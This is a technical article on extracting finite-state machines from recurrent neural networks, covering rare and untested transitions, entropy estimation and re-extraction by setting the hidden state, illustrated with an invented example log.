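# Re-extracting rare states of a recurrent network by setting its hidden state and testing inputs

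## Recurrent networks and the finite-state machines extracted from them

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next, so its output can depend on much earlier symbols. The vector may hold hundreds of numbers, none with an obvious meaning, which makes a trained network hard to check or explain. Since the early 1990s, researchers have therefore tried to describe these networks with finite-state machines, which have a limited list of states and a rule for moving between them. They hope that a fairly small machine will reproduce the network's behaviour closely enough to be used in its place. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extends this work to networks whose inputs are vectors of real numbers.

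Most extracted machines come from a log of the inputs, hidden states and outputs recorded while the network runs. Such a machine is least reliable for situations the network rarely entered, because it may have only one or two observations of them. Some combinations of situation and input symbol may not appear in the log at all. In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) extract machines that inflect words and convert spelling to pronunciation. They add artificial strings because they judge the training strings alone very unlikely to exhibit every possible transition. Jacobsson (2006), in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, suggested a more direct remedy called re-extraction, which involves putting the network in or near the poorly documented hidden state and testing it there.

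### The network as a state machine

Write h(t) for the hidden state after t symbols and x(t+1) for the next symbol, coded as a vector. The network computes

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t+1))
y(t+1) = G(h(t+1))

where y is the output and h(0) is a fixed starting state. In the simplest design, the Elman network, F multiplies the old hidden state by one matrix of weights and the input by another, adds the results and passes each component of the sum through a squashing function. Extraction methods mostly ignore such details. Jacobsson folds the weights into the two functions, and this is one reason why the same method can work on many kinds of network, provided that training has stopped and that the whole hidden state is open to inspection. "Whole" matters here. For a network with several layers, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and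 Counterexamples*, join the layers' vectors into one long vector, since any part left out could affect what happens next.

The equations imply that the past influences the future only through h(t). If two input strings bring the network to exactly the same hidden state, the network will produce the same outputs for both, whatever input follows. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) uses this fact to decide when two strings belong to the same state of a machine. An experimenter who has stored a hidden state can also restart the network from it without replaying the string that led there.

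A deterministic finite-state machine has the same form. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite alphabet of input symbols, a starting state, a function that gives the next state for each pair of state and symbol, and a function that gives the output. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, covers networks and finite-state machines with a single definition. The only difference that concerns extraction is the set of states, which is finite for the machine and a continuous space of vectors for the network. (In some machines the output belongs to the state, as here, and in others to the move between states. The two kinds have equal computing power.)

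Parity makes a convenient example. The task is to read a string of 0s and 1s and output 1 whenever the number of 1s so far is odd, and 0 otherwise. Two states suffice:

| State | Output | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | 0 | Even | Odd |
| Odd | 1 | Odd | Even |

On the string 1011, the machine moves from Even to Odd, stays in Odd on the 0, returns to Even, and ends in Odd. It outputs 1, which is correct because the string has an odd number of 1s.

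Van Rossem and Saxe trained a network with 100 hidden units on every parity string up to length 10, and it still gave correct outputs on strings as long as 10,000. They extracted a machine by treating each distinct hidden state as a state. This machine had far more than two states, but most were redundant. When they merged the states that gave the same outputs for every continuation, they got the two-state machine in the table.

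### From hidden states to a machine

Jacobsson surveyed the extraction methods published up to the mid-2000s and found four recurring steps: quantize the hidden states, gather data by running the network on inputs, build a finite-state machine from the observed transitions, and minimize it.

Quantizing means dividing the continuous space of hidden states into a finite number of regions. The rule that assigns each hidden state to a region is the quantizer. All the hidden states in a region form a macrostate, which the extracted machine treats as one state. The oldest quantizer divides the range of every hidden unit into q equal intervals. In an example from *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), q is 2 and the threshold is 0.5, so the hidden state (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) falls in the region (1, 0, 0). A network with N units has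 q^N regions. According to Weiss and colleagues, the technique first appeared on eight-unit networks, which have 256 regions when q = 2. A hundred units give about 10^30. A network enters only a small fraction of its regions, but the method still performed poorly when Marzouk tried it on networks of 50 to 150 units, and its running time on the larger ones was excessive.

The common alternative is k-means clustering. The experimenter chooses k and places k points among the recorded hidden states. The algorithm assigns each hidden state to its nearest point, moves each point to the average of the states assigned to it, and repeats until the points stop moving. Each final point is a model vector, a single hidden state that represents its macrostate. The number of macrostates no longer depends on the number of hidden units. But because a model vector is an average, the network may never have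 produced it.

If k is too small, the quantizer can make a deterministic network look random. Suppose that on some symbol the network always moves from region A to region C, and from region B to region D. If the quantizer lumps A and B together, the combined macrostate will seem to lead sometimes to C and sometimes to D. Wang and colleagues describe this effect and find that raising k beyond a certain value reduces it, and that further increases add little except computation.

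All of this assumes that hidden states with the same future outputs lie close together. Van Rossem and Saxe's parity experiment gives some reason to expect this of a well-trained network. Pairs of hidden states moved closer together during training, and in all 103,460 pairs that merged, both states had the same outputs for every possible future input. But many pairs with matching outputs never merged, which is why the raw machine had so many redundant states. Parity is also a task that a finite-state machine can solve exactly, and critics have questioned whether dividing up a continuous space is legitimate in general.

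Once the quantizer is in place, the extractor fills in a table with the next macrostate for each macrostate and input symbol, and an output for each macrostate. Standard minimisation algorithms then merge states that give the same outputs on every possible continuation. Merging them does not change the machine's behaviour, so any error in the finished machine comes from an earlier step. Many of the possible errors depend on how the extractor gathered the data.

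### Searching and sampling

Lee Giles, Christian Omlin and colleagues used breadth-first search to extract a finite-state machine from a recurrent network. The search begins at the network's starting hidden state and records its macrostate. It then feeds the network each symbol of the alphabet, always from that same hidden state, and records which macrostate each symbol leads to. If the macrostate is new, the search adds the resulting hidden state to a queue for testing. Otherwise, it discards that hidden state. The search repeats these steps for each hidden state in the queue until the queue is empty, so it tests each macrostate only from the first hidden state found there.

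With a quantizer that separates the two parity states, four tests are enough to extract the finite-state machine. From the starting state, input 0 leads back to Even, and input 1 leads to a new macrostate, Odd. From the hidden state stored for Odd, input 0 leads to Odd and input 1 to Even.

If the search finishes, its machine is complete, because every macrostate on the list has a transition for every symbol. It is also deterministic, because the search tests each pair of macrostate and symbol exactly once, from a single hidden state. The table would therefore be deterministic even if the hidden states within a macrostate behaved quite differently. Jacobsson gives the example of a macrostate that contains both accepting and rejecting hidden states, where the machine takes the output of whichever hidden state the search reached first.

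A 1993 variant by Zeng and colleagues starts each test from the model vector of a k-means cluster. A hidden state is reachable if some input string produces it from the normal starting state. Every state stored in the original search is reachable, so restarting from it only avoids feeding that string again, but a model vector may not be reachable.

Sampling instead logs the network's hidden states as it processes strings from its domain, the source of the inputs it receives in use. The extractor then maps the hidden states to macrostates and counts how often each macrostate led to each other one on each symbol. Every state and transition in the resulting machine therefore reflects the network's behavior on realistic input, and the counts record how often that behavior occurred. The machine may be incomplete, because a symbol may never have arrived while the network was in a given macrostate.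 It may also be nondeterministic, because two hidden states in one macrostate may lead to different macrostates on the same symbol.

According to Jacobsson, Schellhammer and colleagues (1998) kept only the most frequent of several conflicting transitions and sent every missing transition to a special "rescue state" so that the machine could continue. Keeping only the most frequent transition is still used, but it removes rare behaviour. If a macrostate led to C ninety-five times and to D five times, the extractor drops the transition to D, whether the five cases were noise from a crude quantizer or a genuine exception. Jacobsson's own extractor instead keeps the frequencies and produces a stochastic machine, which has probabilities on its transitions.

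In a 2003 study that the thesis reprints, Jacobsson and Tom Ziemke measured how much of what a breadth-first search finds is irrelevant to the domain. They trained a hundred small networks on each of three next-symbol prediction tasks until the networks made no avoidable errors, then compared the regions that the search visited with those that each network visited on its own domain. The excess was greatest for a six-letter language made by stringing together the syllables ba, dii and guuu in random order. After most letters only one letter can follow, but the search tries all six. In another language, each run of 0s was followed by an equally long run of 1s, but the search might test 00011110, which can never occur in the domain.

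The surplus affected the machines as well as the running time. As Jacobsson and Ziemke made the quantizer finer, the extracted machine seemed to stabilize for 84% of the networks on the simplest, two-symbol task but for only 2% of the six-letter networks, although every network predicted its language perfectly. The networks had just two hidden units each, so these percentages may not hold for larger ones. The cause would still apply, because a search with a bigger alphabet tries more symbols that the domain would not have supplied at that point. Jacobsson and Ziemke therefore recommended sampling for most real prediction tasks.

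That recommendation makes rare states harder to recover, because a log from the domain leaves out relevant strings that happened not to occur as well as irrelevant ones. Ginn and colleagues compromise between the two methods. For word inflection, they recombine the grammatical tags and words of the training set. For the other tasks, they generate all strings of up to six symbols that the short sequences seen in training allow. They then record the network running on both these strings and the real ones.

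### Fidelity and accuracy

An extracted machine can be good in two senses. Its fidelity is how closely it reproduces the network, mistakes included. Its accuracy is how well it performs the task the network was meant to learn. For strings w drawn from some source, with M(w) the machine's output, N(w) the network's and T(w) the correct one,

fidelity = probability that M(w) = N(w)
accuracy = probability that M(w) = T(w).

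An extracted machine's fidelity to the network equals its accuracy on the task when the network is perfect, but the two differ when the network makes errors. A machine with perfect fidelity has exactly the network's error rate.

A parity network could have one defect: on every fifth 1 in an unbroken run, it fails to switch. After 11111, it would output 0 instead of the correct 1. The two-state machine from the table outputs 1, so it computes parity correctly but describes this network wrongly. A faithful machine outputs 0, and it needs ten states because it must track the length of the current run as well as the parity. The two-state machine is the right choice for checking parity, but predicting what the network will do requires the ten-state machine.

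Much of the early work aimed for accuracy. Giles and colleagues proposed starting with q = 2 and raising it until the extracted machine agreed with the training data. This rule would reject a faithful machine whenever the network had got some of those data wrong. Several groups reported with satisfaction that their machines outperformed the networks they came from, and Wang and colleagues found the same on long strings. This is useful to someone who needs a good recogniser, but it is a defect in a description of the network, because the two disagree on every string that the machine gets right and the network gets wrong. Jacobsson found no study in his survey that tested fidelity separately from accuracy, and he argued that fidelity should be the criterion when the purpose is to analyse a network.

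Faults of the kind imagined above do occur in real networks. Weiss and colleagues found that some networks with 100% accuracy on both their training and test strings had not learned the intended language. An extraction method that favours accuracy would tend to leave such faults out of the machine it extracts.

Fidelity also has a weakness, because its value depends on where the test strings come from. Marzouk objects to methods that weight all strings equally. If a network classifies the sentiment of sentences, the extracted machine's agreement with it on "Be to tree" should matter less than its agreement on "I am happy". Drawing the test strings from the domain answers this objection but brings back the bias of the log. If runs of five 1s appear in one string in a million, the two-state parity machine will agree with the defective network on almost every test string, and its measured fidelity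 will be close to perfect.

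## Rare, uncertain and untested transitions

An entry in an extracted machine's transition table can be unreliable for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. An invented log helps to tell them apart. It covers 10,000 steps of a network that reads the symbols a, b and c. The quantizer has sorted the hidden states into macrostates A, B and C, and every string starts in A. The entries of interest are these:

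| Macrostate and symbol | Times observed | Next macrostate |
|---|---|---|
| A on b | 100 | A 60 times, B 40 times |
| C on a | 11 | C every time |
| C on b | 1 | A |
| C on c | 0 | None recorded |

The network was in state C at only 12 of the 10,000 steps, so the log holds little evidence about what it does from there.

There are many observations of A on b, but they split 60–40 between different next states. Another thousand would measure the split more precisely without explaining it. The network is deterministic, so the hidden states in A must differ in some way that the quantizer doesn't capture, and the remedy is to divide A.

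Input c never occurred in state C. Jacobsson calls such a pair a dead transition. No data shows which state the machine should move to next, so that state can only be found with a new test or guessed.

Finally, a hidden state may be unreachable, and the average of the twelve recorded in C could be an example. No log can establish that a state is unreachable, because some untried string might reach it. A gap in the table therefore looks the same whether the transition is rare or impossible.

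### Why one observation looks certain

Jacobsson measures the uncertainty of a transition by its conditional entropy. For a macrostate q and a symbol x, let p(r | q, x) be the share of recorded cases in which the next macrostate was r. Then

H(next | q, x) = − Σ p(r | q, x) log₂ p(r | q, x),

where the sum runs over all macrostates r. The entropy is 0 when every case had the same result, and 1 bit when two results were equally common, as with a fair coin. For A on b it is

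−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4) = 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.97 bits.

For state C on input b, the only share is 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the entropy is 0. Jacobsson also calculates an entropy for the network's output in the same way.

By this measure, the transition from C on b is completely certain, but only because it was observed once. A single observation always gives an entropy estimate of 0, even if the hidden states in C really split 60–40 on b, which would make the true entropy 0.97 bits.

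This is an extreme form of a general bias. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves that entropy calculated from observed shares is, on average, no higher than the true entropy. *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023) sets out a standard correction, which adds (N₀ − 1)/2N, where N is the number of observations and N₀ the number of different results among them. The formula uses natural logarithms, so the answer needs converting to bits. For A on b, the correction adds less than 0.01 bits. For C on b, the case that most needs correcting, it adds nothing because N₀ is 1.

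Another approach is to add an imaginary observation of each possible result before calculating the shares. With three macrostates, the entropies become:

| Macrostate and symbol | From the log alone | With one case added per result |
|---|---|---|
| C on c | No data | 1.58 bits |
| C on b | 0 | 1.50 bits |
| A on b | 0.97 bits | 1.04 bits |
| C on a | 0 | 0.73 bits |

This order is more sensible, with the untested transition at the top. But the figures depend on the number of imaginary cases added, and *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) warns that a poor choice can be worse than no correction. With forty macrostates instead of three, forty imaginary cases would outweigh the eleven real ones for C on a. The method also puts two different problems on the same scale. A on b scores high because its hidden states behave differently, while C on b scores high because the log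 contains so little data on it.

Often it is simpler to calculate how common other results could be even though none were observed. If n independent observations all agree, the 95% upper limit on the share of other results is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This limit is 0.3% after 1,000 observations, but 24% for C on a, which was observed eleven times, and 95% for C on b, which was observed once. Other results could therefore still be fairly common for C on a, and could make up almost any share for C on b.

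The bias also affects how the machine is extracted. Jacobsson's extractor, CrySSMEx, starts with a single macrostate and repeatedly splits those with nonzero entropy, merging equivalent ones as it goes, until every entropy is zero. Splitting a macrostate divides its observations among the new ones, so some entropies may fall to zero because each new macrostate has too few observations to include different outcomes. Jacobsson recognises this danger for chaotic systems, where only the size of the log limits the size of the machine, and advises stopping before the extractor has memorised the data.

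### The closed-world assumption

Jacobsson's machine contains only what occurred in the log, which he calls a closed-world assumption. Calculating the shares for a dead transition would mean dividing zero by zero, so he sets all the probabilities to zero. This makes the entropy zero too, though he acknowledges that entropy doesn't quite work this way normally. C on c, which nobody has tried, therefore gets the same score as C on a.

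The zeros also affect how the machine runs. It keeps a probability for each macrostate, not just one current macrostate. Suppose A has probability 0.9 and C has probability 0.1 when the symbol c arrives, and the log has many cases of A on c. The 0.9 passes to the macrostates that follow A, but the 0.1 disappears because C has no transition on c. The remaining probabilities sum to 0.9, and an optional step rescales them to 1. The machine has then dropped the possibility that the network was in C, only because the log has no example of c arriving there. Jacobsson considered sending the lost probability to an extra "dead" state, but he preferred every state of the machine to correspond to something in the network.

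Missing transitions can also cause the extractor to merge macrostates that are not equivalent. CrySSMEx looks for evidence that two macrostates differ, and it finds none on a symbol that the log lacks for either of them. Suppose B and C give the same outputs after a and b but would differ after c. The log has no c at C, so it contains no evidence against merging them. The merged macrostate then takes its transition on c from the observations of B. This fills the gap in the table even though C was never tested on c, and the new entry is wrong for C. Jacobsson notes that querying the network for the missing transitions would resolve this but would break the closed-world assumption.

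Dead transitions seemed to Jacobsson very common in his experiments, though he did not count them systematically. They were most obvious in the language made from ba, dii and guuu, where most of the gaps are for letters that the domain never supplies at that point. A user of the machine would not need those transitions, but the machine's table does not distinguish them from gaps that a longer log would have filled.

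The table also does not separate well-supported transitions from poorly supported ones. The machine stores proportions, and a result seen 60 times in 100 has the same proportion as one seen 3 times in 5. The extractor uses counts to calculate these proportions, but the finished machine leaves them out. As Jacobsson points out, a transition that occurred once can therefore look identical to one that occurred a thousand times. He expects the machine to fail first at the poorly supported transitions, its "weakest links". At dead transitions, it makes no prediction. He proposes storing with each macrostate the number of times the network visited it, which would add little overhead. A count for each transition would be even more useful, because C's total of 12 visits does not show that only one of them tested b.

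### How often a log misses something

If an event has probability p at each step and the steps are independent, the chance that it is absent from a log of n steps is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 1/10,000 and n = 10,000, the chance that a log misses the event is 37%, even though the event occurs once per log on average. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 3/p steps, here 30,000, and a 99% chance takes about 46,000. Even then, a transition seen only once is in the same position as C on b is now.

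If an event never occurs in n independent steps, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. C on c never occurred in 10,000 steps, which is still compatible with a rate of about three in every 10,000.

Missing transitions that are individually rare can together affect many strings. If a network has 100 different transitions that each occur on average once in 10,000 steps, a log of 10,000 steps will miss about 37 of them. These 37 account for only 0.37% of steps, so they would barely affect a step-by-step comparison of machine and network. But a string of 100 symbols has about a 31% chance of using at least one of them.

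The number of missing transitions is unknown, but the Good–Turing estimator, from the 1950s, estimates how often they would occur. It divides the number of items seen exactly once by the length of the sample. If C on b is the only pair of macrostate and symbol observed exactly once in the 10,000-step log, about one step in 10,000 should involve a pair that the log lacks.

The steps of a recurrent network are not independent, because each hidden state depends on the one before. *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) shows that the Good–Turing estimator can fail badly in such cases. Its example is a "sticky" process that usually stays in its current state and, with a small probability s, jumps to a state chosen at random. In n steps it visits only about ns different states. If there are many more possible states than steps, at least three quarters of the probability remains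 unseen. But the process stays in most states for several steps, so few states appear in the sample exactly once, and the estimate of the unseen probability is no higher than s, which makes the sample look nearly complete.

Pananjady and colleagues fix the estimator by ignoring a window of neighbouring steps when they check whether an item appears elsewhere in the sequence. The error of their version depends on the sequence's length divided by its mixing time, and not on the number of possible states. The mixing time is roughly the number of steps until a past state has little effect on the current one, so a long log from a network with a long mixing time may contain much less information than its length suggests.

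Dependence also changes the chance of missing a particular event. If the event comes in runs, the waits between runs are longer than they would be between the same number of isolated occurrences. *Hitting times of threshold exceedances and their distributions* (2015) approximates the chance of seeing no occurrences of a rare event in k steps as exp(−θkp), where p is the event's probability at each step. The extremal index θ lies between 0 and 1. *Distribution and Dependence of Extremes in Network Sampling Processes* (2014) explains that, under suitable conditions, θ is one divided by the average length of a run. *Extremal Index, Hitting Time Statistics and periodicity* (2010) applies the same index to deterministic systems, which is useful here because a recurrent network is deterministic once its input is fixed.

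In the invented log, the symbol a kept the network in C all eleven times and b then took it out, so the network must have entered C only once and stayed for twelve steps in a row. If the twelve visits had been independent, with p = 12/10,000, C would be absent from a log of this length about six times in a million. If runs of twelve are typical of C, θ is 1/12, the chance of missing C is 37%, and the number of steps needed for a 95% chance of seeing it rises from 2,500 to 30,000.

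The run also weakens the evidence about C on a. The 24% limit assumed eleven independent cases, but these came from a single string and perhaps from nearly identical hidden states. Only one recorded step led into C, so an extractor that keeps only the most frequent result for each macrostate and symbol could delete that step and leave the machine with no path to C. Counting the separate strings that support a transition is safer than counting steps, because the network returns to its starting state before each string.

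### Gaps in machines for natural language

For a network that reads text, every word in the vocabulary is a symbol, and most words are rare. *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages* (Wei, Zhang and Sun, 2022) studies the resulting gaps in the extracted transitions, which it calls transition sparsity. One of the paper's two networks sorted news titles into seven categories, and the other classified Wikipedia discussion comments as toxic or not. The networks' states were grouped by their output probabilities into macrostates, 40 for the titles and 20 for the comments.

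The news data had 205,927 words in total, 20,317 of them different. Wei and colleagues assumed that word frequencies follow Zipf's law, which means that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. The median word then occurs about 2N/(m ln m) times, where N is the total number of words and m is the vocabulary size. This is about twice for the news data, so each word in the less frequent half of the vocabulary has no recorded transition from at least 38 of the 40 macrostates. A cruder count gives a similar result. There are more than 800,000 pairs of macrostate and word, so the data could cover only a quarter of them even if no pair occurred twice.

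Wei and colleagues filled these gaps without running any new tests. They assumed that similar macrostates respond to a word in similar ways, and that many words leave the network roughly where it was. For macrostate i and a word never seen there, the filled-in probability of moving to macrostate j is

β × [Σₖ w(i,k) T(k,j)] / [Σₗ Σₖ w(i,k) T(k,l)] + (1 − β) × δ(i,j).

T(k,j) is the number of times the word took the network from macrostate k to macrostate j. The weight w(i,k) is the exponential of minus the distance between the average outputs of i and k, so macrostates with closer average outputs count for more. δ(i,j) is 1 if i and j are the same macrostate and 0 otherwise. The setting β, between 0 and 1, divides the probability between transitions borrowed from other macrostates and staying in i.

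In their worked example, a word took the network from macrostate 1 to itself once and to macrostate 2 three times. From macrostate 2, it led once to macrostate 1 and once back to macrostate 2. There are no data for macrostate 3. It is closer to macrostate 1 than to macrostate 2, so the counts from macrostate 1 get twice the weight. The weighted counts are 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 for moving to macrostate 1 and 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 for moving to macrostate 2, or 30% and 70%. With β = 0.5, the filled-in probabilities for macrostate 3 are 0.15 for moving to macrostate 1, 0.35 for moving to macrostate 2 and 0.5 for staying in macrostate 3.

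They measured fidelity as the share of test texts on which the machine and the network chose the same label:

| Treatment of missing transitions | News titles | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Zero probabilities | 26% | 57% |
| Equal probabilities | 60% | 86% |
| Borrowing from similar macrostates (β = 0.3) | 80% | 91% |
| Borrowing, with an extra chance of staying put on every word | 82% | 92% |
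| The same, with the log enlarged by altered sentences | 84% | 94% |

With zeros in the gaps, the machine's probability fell to zero on most sentences, so it had no basis for choosing a label. Only the last row uses new observations of the network. Wei and colleagues replaced some words with synonyms and others with a marker for an unknown word, then recorded the network on the new sentences. This added only two percentage points to the best machine, but five on the news titles when the gaps held equal probabilities, so new data helped more when the guesses for the gaps were poor.

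These are large gains for little computation, but they come from tasks that suit the guess. Most words in a news title barely change its likely topic, so "stay put" is often right. In the parity task, the guess can fail. If the log lacks the transition from Odd on the symbol 1, staying put predicts Odd, and so does borrowing from Even, the only other macrostate, which goes to Odd on 1. The filled-in entry is therefore Odd with certainty for any value of β, but the correct answer is Even. Testing the network once on this transition would have shown the correct answer. Filling gaps this way assumes that similar macrostates have similar transitions, so it will miss rare exceptions.

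An extended study by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested the settings. Borrowing beat equal probabilities for values of β up to about 0.7 and did best below about 0.5, where staying in the same macrostate has most of the weight. When they raised the number of macrostates from 10 to 50, machines with zeros or equal probabilities got steadily worse, because the same data had to cover more pairs. Dividing A with a finer quantizer might remove the conflict on b, but it would also spread A's observations over two macrostates and could leave new gaps for other symbols.

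Later extractors still depend on where their data come from. When Ginn and colleagues left out their artificial strings, the accuracy of their machines for inflection and pronunciation fell by up to 8 percentage points. When transitions conflict, their extractor splits the macrostate only if each result meets a minimum count, and otherwise deletes the rarer transition. This rule would keep a transition like C on b, which was seen once and never contradicted, but delete an equally rare exception to a common transition. The problem is worse for the real-valued inputs of *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*. With an infinite alphabet, a log can contain only a tiny part of the possible symbols, so the machine's transitions have to cover whole ranges of untested inputs.

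## Setting the hidden state and feeding the network inputs

A longer log would slowly fill some of the gaps in C's part of the table. The invented network spent 12 of its 10,000 steps in C, so collecting another 600 steps there would take about 500,000 steps of ordinary running, and c might never arrive while the network was in C. Re-extraction avoids the wait because the tester writes a hidden state from C directly into the network, feeds it c and looks at the result.

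### Jacobsson's proposal

Jacobsson made the proposal in two sentences of his thesis, in a list of goals for future extraction methods. He wanted users to be able to stop an extractor at any time and to get a better machine the longer it ran. He suggested that one way to keep improving the machine was to return to rules that were uncertain or rare but possibly important and query the network about them. The tester would set the network's hidden state to or near the chosen macrostate's model vector, or a similar representative, and see how the network responds to a range of inputs.

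He took the idea of querying from Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik, who proposed it in 1994 for feedforward networks. Those networks have no memory, so a query is just an input, but a query to a recurrent network must also specify a hidden state.

The proposal leaves open practical questions such as how near the model vector to start, how many starting states to use and what to do with the results. At the end of the thesis, Jacobsson returns to the subject and describes forcing the network along its dead transitions while the quantizer labels the resulting hidden states. He notes that the network has to be running for this, because the extracted machine does not show where a dead transition leads. He presents all of this as future work, without an experiment.

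A limited search found no later tests of re-extraction. Jacobsson's own next study, *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing* (Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, 2007), extracted machines only from recorded runs of a network that predicted the next word of simple English sentences. The log covered 200 sentences of a single form, such as "boys that see girl like woman". The network had a vocabulary of thirty words, but whenever it predicted a noun, the next word in the log was one of only eight nouns, all for people. In the first extracted machine with more than one state, the other 22 words therefore had dead transitions from the state that predicts a noun. Twelve of these words were verbs, "that" and the end-of-sentence marker, which the network's training language does not allow at that point. The other ten were animal nouns, which it does allow. Re-extraction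 could have tested each of those ten with one step from a stored hidden state.

Dead transitions could also disrupt the extractor, which merges macrostates unless it finds a difference between them in the log. Jacobsson and colleagues point out that a macrostate with no outgoing transitions would have caused all macrostates to merge into one, though this did not happen in their experiments.

### The procedure step by step

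The proposal can be turned into six steps:

1. Choose the macrostate to test, here C.
2. Choose starting states in or near C. Pass each one through the quantizer and drop any that falls in another macrostate, because added noise can push a hidden state over the border.
3. Load a starting state into the network and feed it one symbol. Reload the same starting state before trying the next symbol, because the previous one has changed it.
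4. Use the quantizer to assign the resulting hidden state to a macrostate.
5. Record the network's output, together with the complete starting and resulting vectors.
6. Update the machine. If the starting states agree, add the transition. If they disagree in a way that depends on where they lie in C, split C.

In pseudocode:

```
re_extract(network, quantizer, log, C, symbols):
    starts  = choose_starts(members of C in log)
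    starts  = those that the quantizer assigns to C
    results = empty list

    for each h in starts:
        for each x in symbols:
            network.state = copy of h
            network.step(x)
            h2 = copy of network.state
            y  = network.output
            r  = quantizer(h2), or "unknown" if h2 is too far
                 from every model vector
            add (h, x, h2, y, r) to results

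    for each x in symbols:
        if all results on x have the same known r:
            set the transition from C on x to r
        else if r depends on where h lies in C:
            split C, then relabel the log and the results
        else:
            mark C on x as unresolved

    rebuild and minimise the machine
```

In the fourth step, a k-means quantizer will give a familiar label even to a hidden state unlike anything in the log, because it assigns every vector to the nearest model vector, however far away. The same problem arises in *DeepCover* (2024), a method that uses extracted machines to test recurrent networks and predict their errors, when test data take a network outside the known states. *DeepCover* treats a hidden state as new if it lies beyond a maximum distance from the cluster centres. For re-extraction, a natural limit for each macrostate is the greatest distance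 between its model vector and any of its members in the log.

Storing complete vectors in the fifth step takes more space than storing labels, but it lets the tester change the quantizer later and relabel old results without running the network again. The tester should also keep the results separate from the log's counts, because two hundred tests of C don't measure how often the network enters C in use. Jacobsson recommends that each new set of data include all of the previous one, since otherwise the extractor could repeatedly repair one part of the machine while losing another.

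### Choosing the starting states

The smallest test starts from the model vector alone and takes three steps for C, one per symbol. Like a breadth-first search, it cannot show whether the hidden states in C behave differently from one another. The model vector is also an average, so it may lie outside the states that the network visits. Jacobsson used plain averages as CrySSMEx's model vectors because they were the crudest choice available and he wanted to show that the extractor did not need a refined quantizer. He did not choose them with restarting in mind. To his surprise, the machines were as good as those he had obtained with a more sophisticated method. That result concerns how well the vectors divide the space, and a vector that does this well can still be a poor place to restart the network.

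Another difficulty is that CrySSMEx merges macrostates that seem equivalent. A merged macrostate can cover several separate regions, each with its own model vector, and the tester then needs to start near each of them.

Adding noise gives more than one starting state. The simplest kind has the same strength in every direction:

h′ = m + σz

Here m is the model vector, z holds an independent standard normal random number for each hidden unit, and σ sets the strength of the noise. With N units, the noise has a typical length of σ√N. If σ is 0.1, that is 1 for a network of 100 units and about 3.2 for one of 1,000, so small changes in each unit can add up to a large change in the hidden state. Most of that change may also be in directions in which the recorded members of a macrostate don't vary. If they vary along only 5 of 100 directions, on average 95% of the noise's squared length lies along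 the other 95. Most of the tests would then use hidden states quite unlike those in the log.

Fitting the noise to the recorded members avoids this. For n members h₁ to hₙ whose average is m, the tester can compute

h′ = m + λ Σ gᵢ(hᵢ − m) / √(n − 1),

where each gᵢ is an independent standard normal number and λ sets the strength. With λ = 1, the starting states vary as much as the members do in every direction, and units that tend to rise and fall together in the log also do so in the starting states. The noise only moves the hidden state along directions in which the members differ. C has twelve members, so there are at most eleven such directions, however many units the network has.

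This restriction is a drawback when the members are too similar. C's twelve members all come from one visit, so noise fitted to them may be too narrow to represent other visits. A macrostate with one recorded member gets no noise. Fitted noise is also suitable only when the members form a single cloud. If they form two clumps, many of the starting states will fall into the gap between them.

The recorded members have neither of these faults as starting states, because the network produced each one and only the next symbol is new. Testing every symbol from every recorded member of C takes 36 steps, of which 12 are already in the log and 24 remain to be run. The tester also knows the string that led to each member and can use it to judge whether the network's output is correct. But twelve hidden states from a single string are a narrow sample of what C might contain.

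A reasonable compromise is to test the recorded members first, then test copies of each member with a little noise added, instead of adding noise to their average. If the members and their noisy copies give the same result, the new entry does not depend on the exact values of a few vectors. If only some noisy copies behave differently, the noise may be the cause.

### Choosing the inputs

Feeding the network one symbol fills an entry in the table but does not check it. Suppose the symbol c takes a hidden state in C to a new one in B's region. The machine will then treat the new state like any other in B. If all the recorded members of B go to A on the symbol a, but the new state goes to C, it does not belong in B. The tester will only find this out by feeding the network a second symbol. Two hidden states can also produce the same outputs for four symbols and different ones on the fifth.

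The number of steps rises quickly with string length. With three symbols there are 3⁵ = 243 strings of length five, so trying all of them from 200 starting states takes 48,600 runs, or 243,000 steps. Saving the hidden state after each symbol lets strings that begin the same way share their early steps. Each starting state then needs 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 steps, for a total of 72,600. That is still 121 times the 600 steps needed to try each symbol once from every starting state.

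For networks that read text, testing even single symbols takes many steps. The news-title network that Wei, Zhang and Sun studied had a vocabulary of 20,317 words. Feeding it every word from 200 starting states would take more than four million steps, about twenty times the number of words in the dataset. A tester would have to select the words that matter most or use fewer starting states. For longer inputs, a tester could use the endings of strings from the log, which at least resemble what the network receives in use.

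Computing time is less of a problem than it appears from these totals, because the runs are independent and a computer can process many copies of the network's state at once. The 600 tests of C in the example below would fit in a single batch on ordinary hardware.

### Re-extracting C

For the invented network, let the starting states be the twelve recorded members of C and 188 slightly noisy copies of them, spread as evenly as possible over the twelve. The quantizer places all 200 in C. The tester feeds each of them a, b and c in turn, reloading the starting state every time, for a total of 600 steps:

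| Macrostate and symbol | Next macrostate in the log | Next macrostate in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| C on a | C 11 times | C 200 times |
| C on b | A once | A 100 times, B 100 times |
| C on c | None recorded | B 190 times, A 7 times, unknown 3 times |

The result for b contradicts the log, where the transition looked certain. The recorded members are numbered from 1 to 12 in the order the network produced them. In the tests, the odd-numbered members and all their copies go to B on b, and the even-numbered ones go to A. The log's only observation of b happened to start from member 12.

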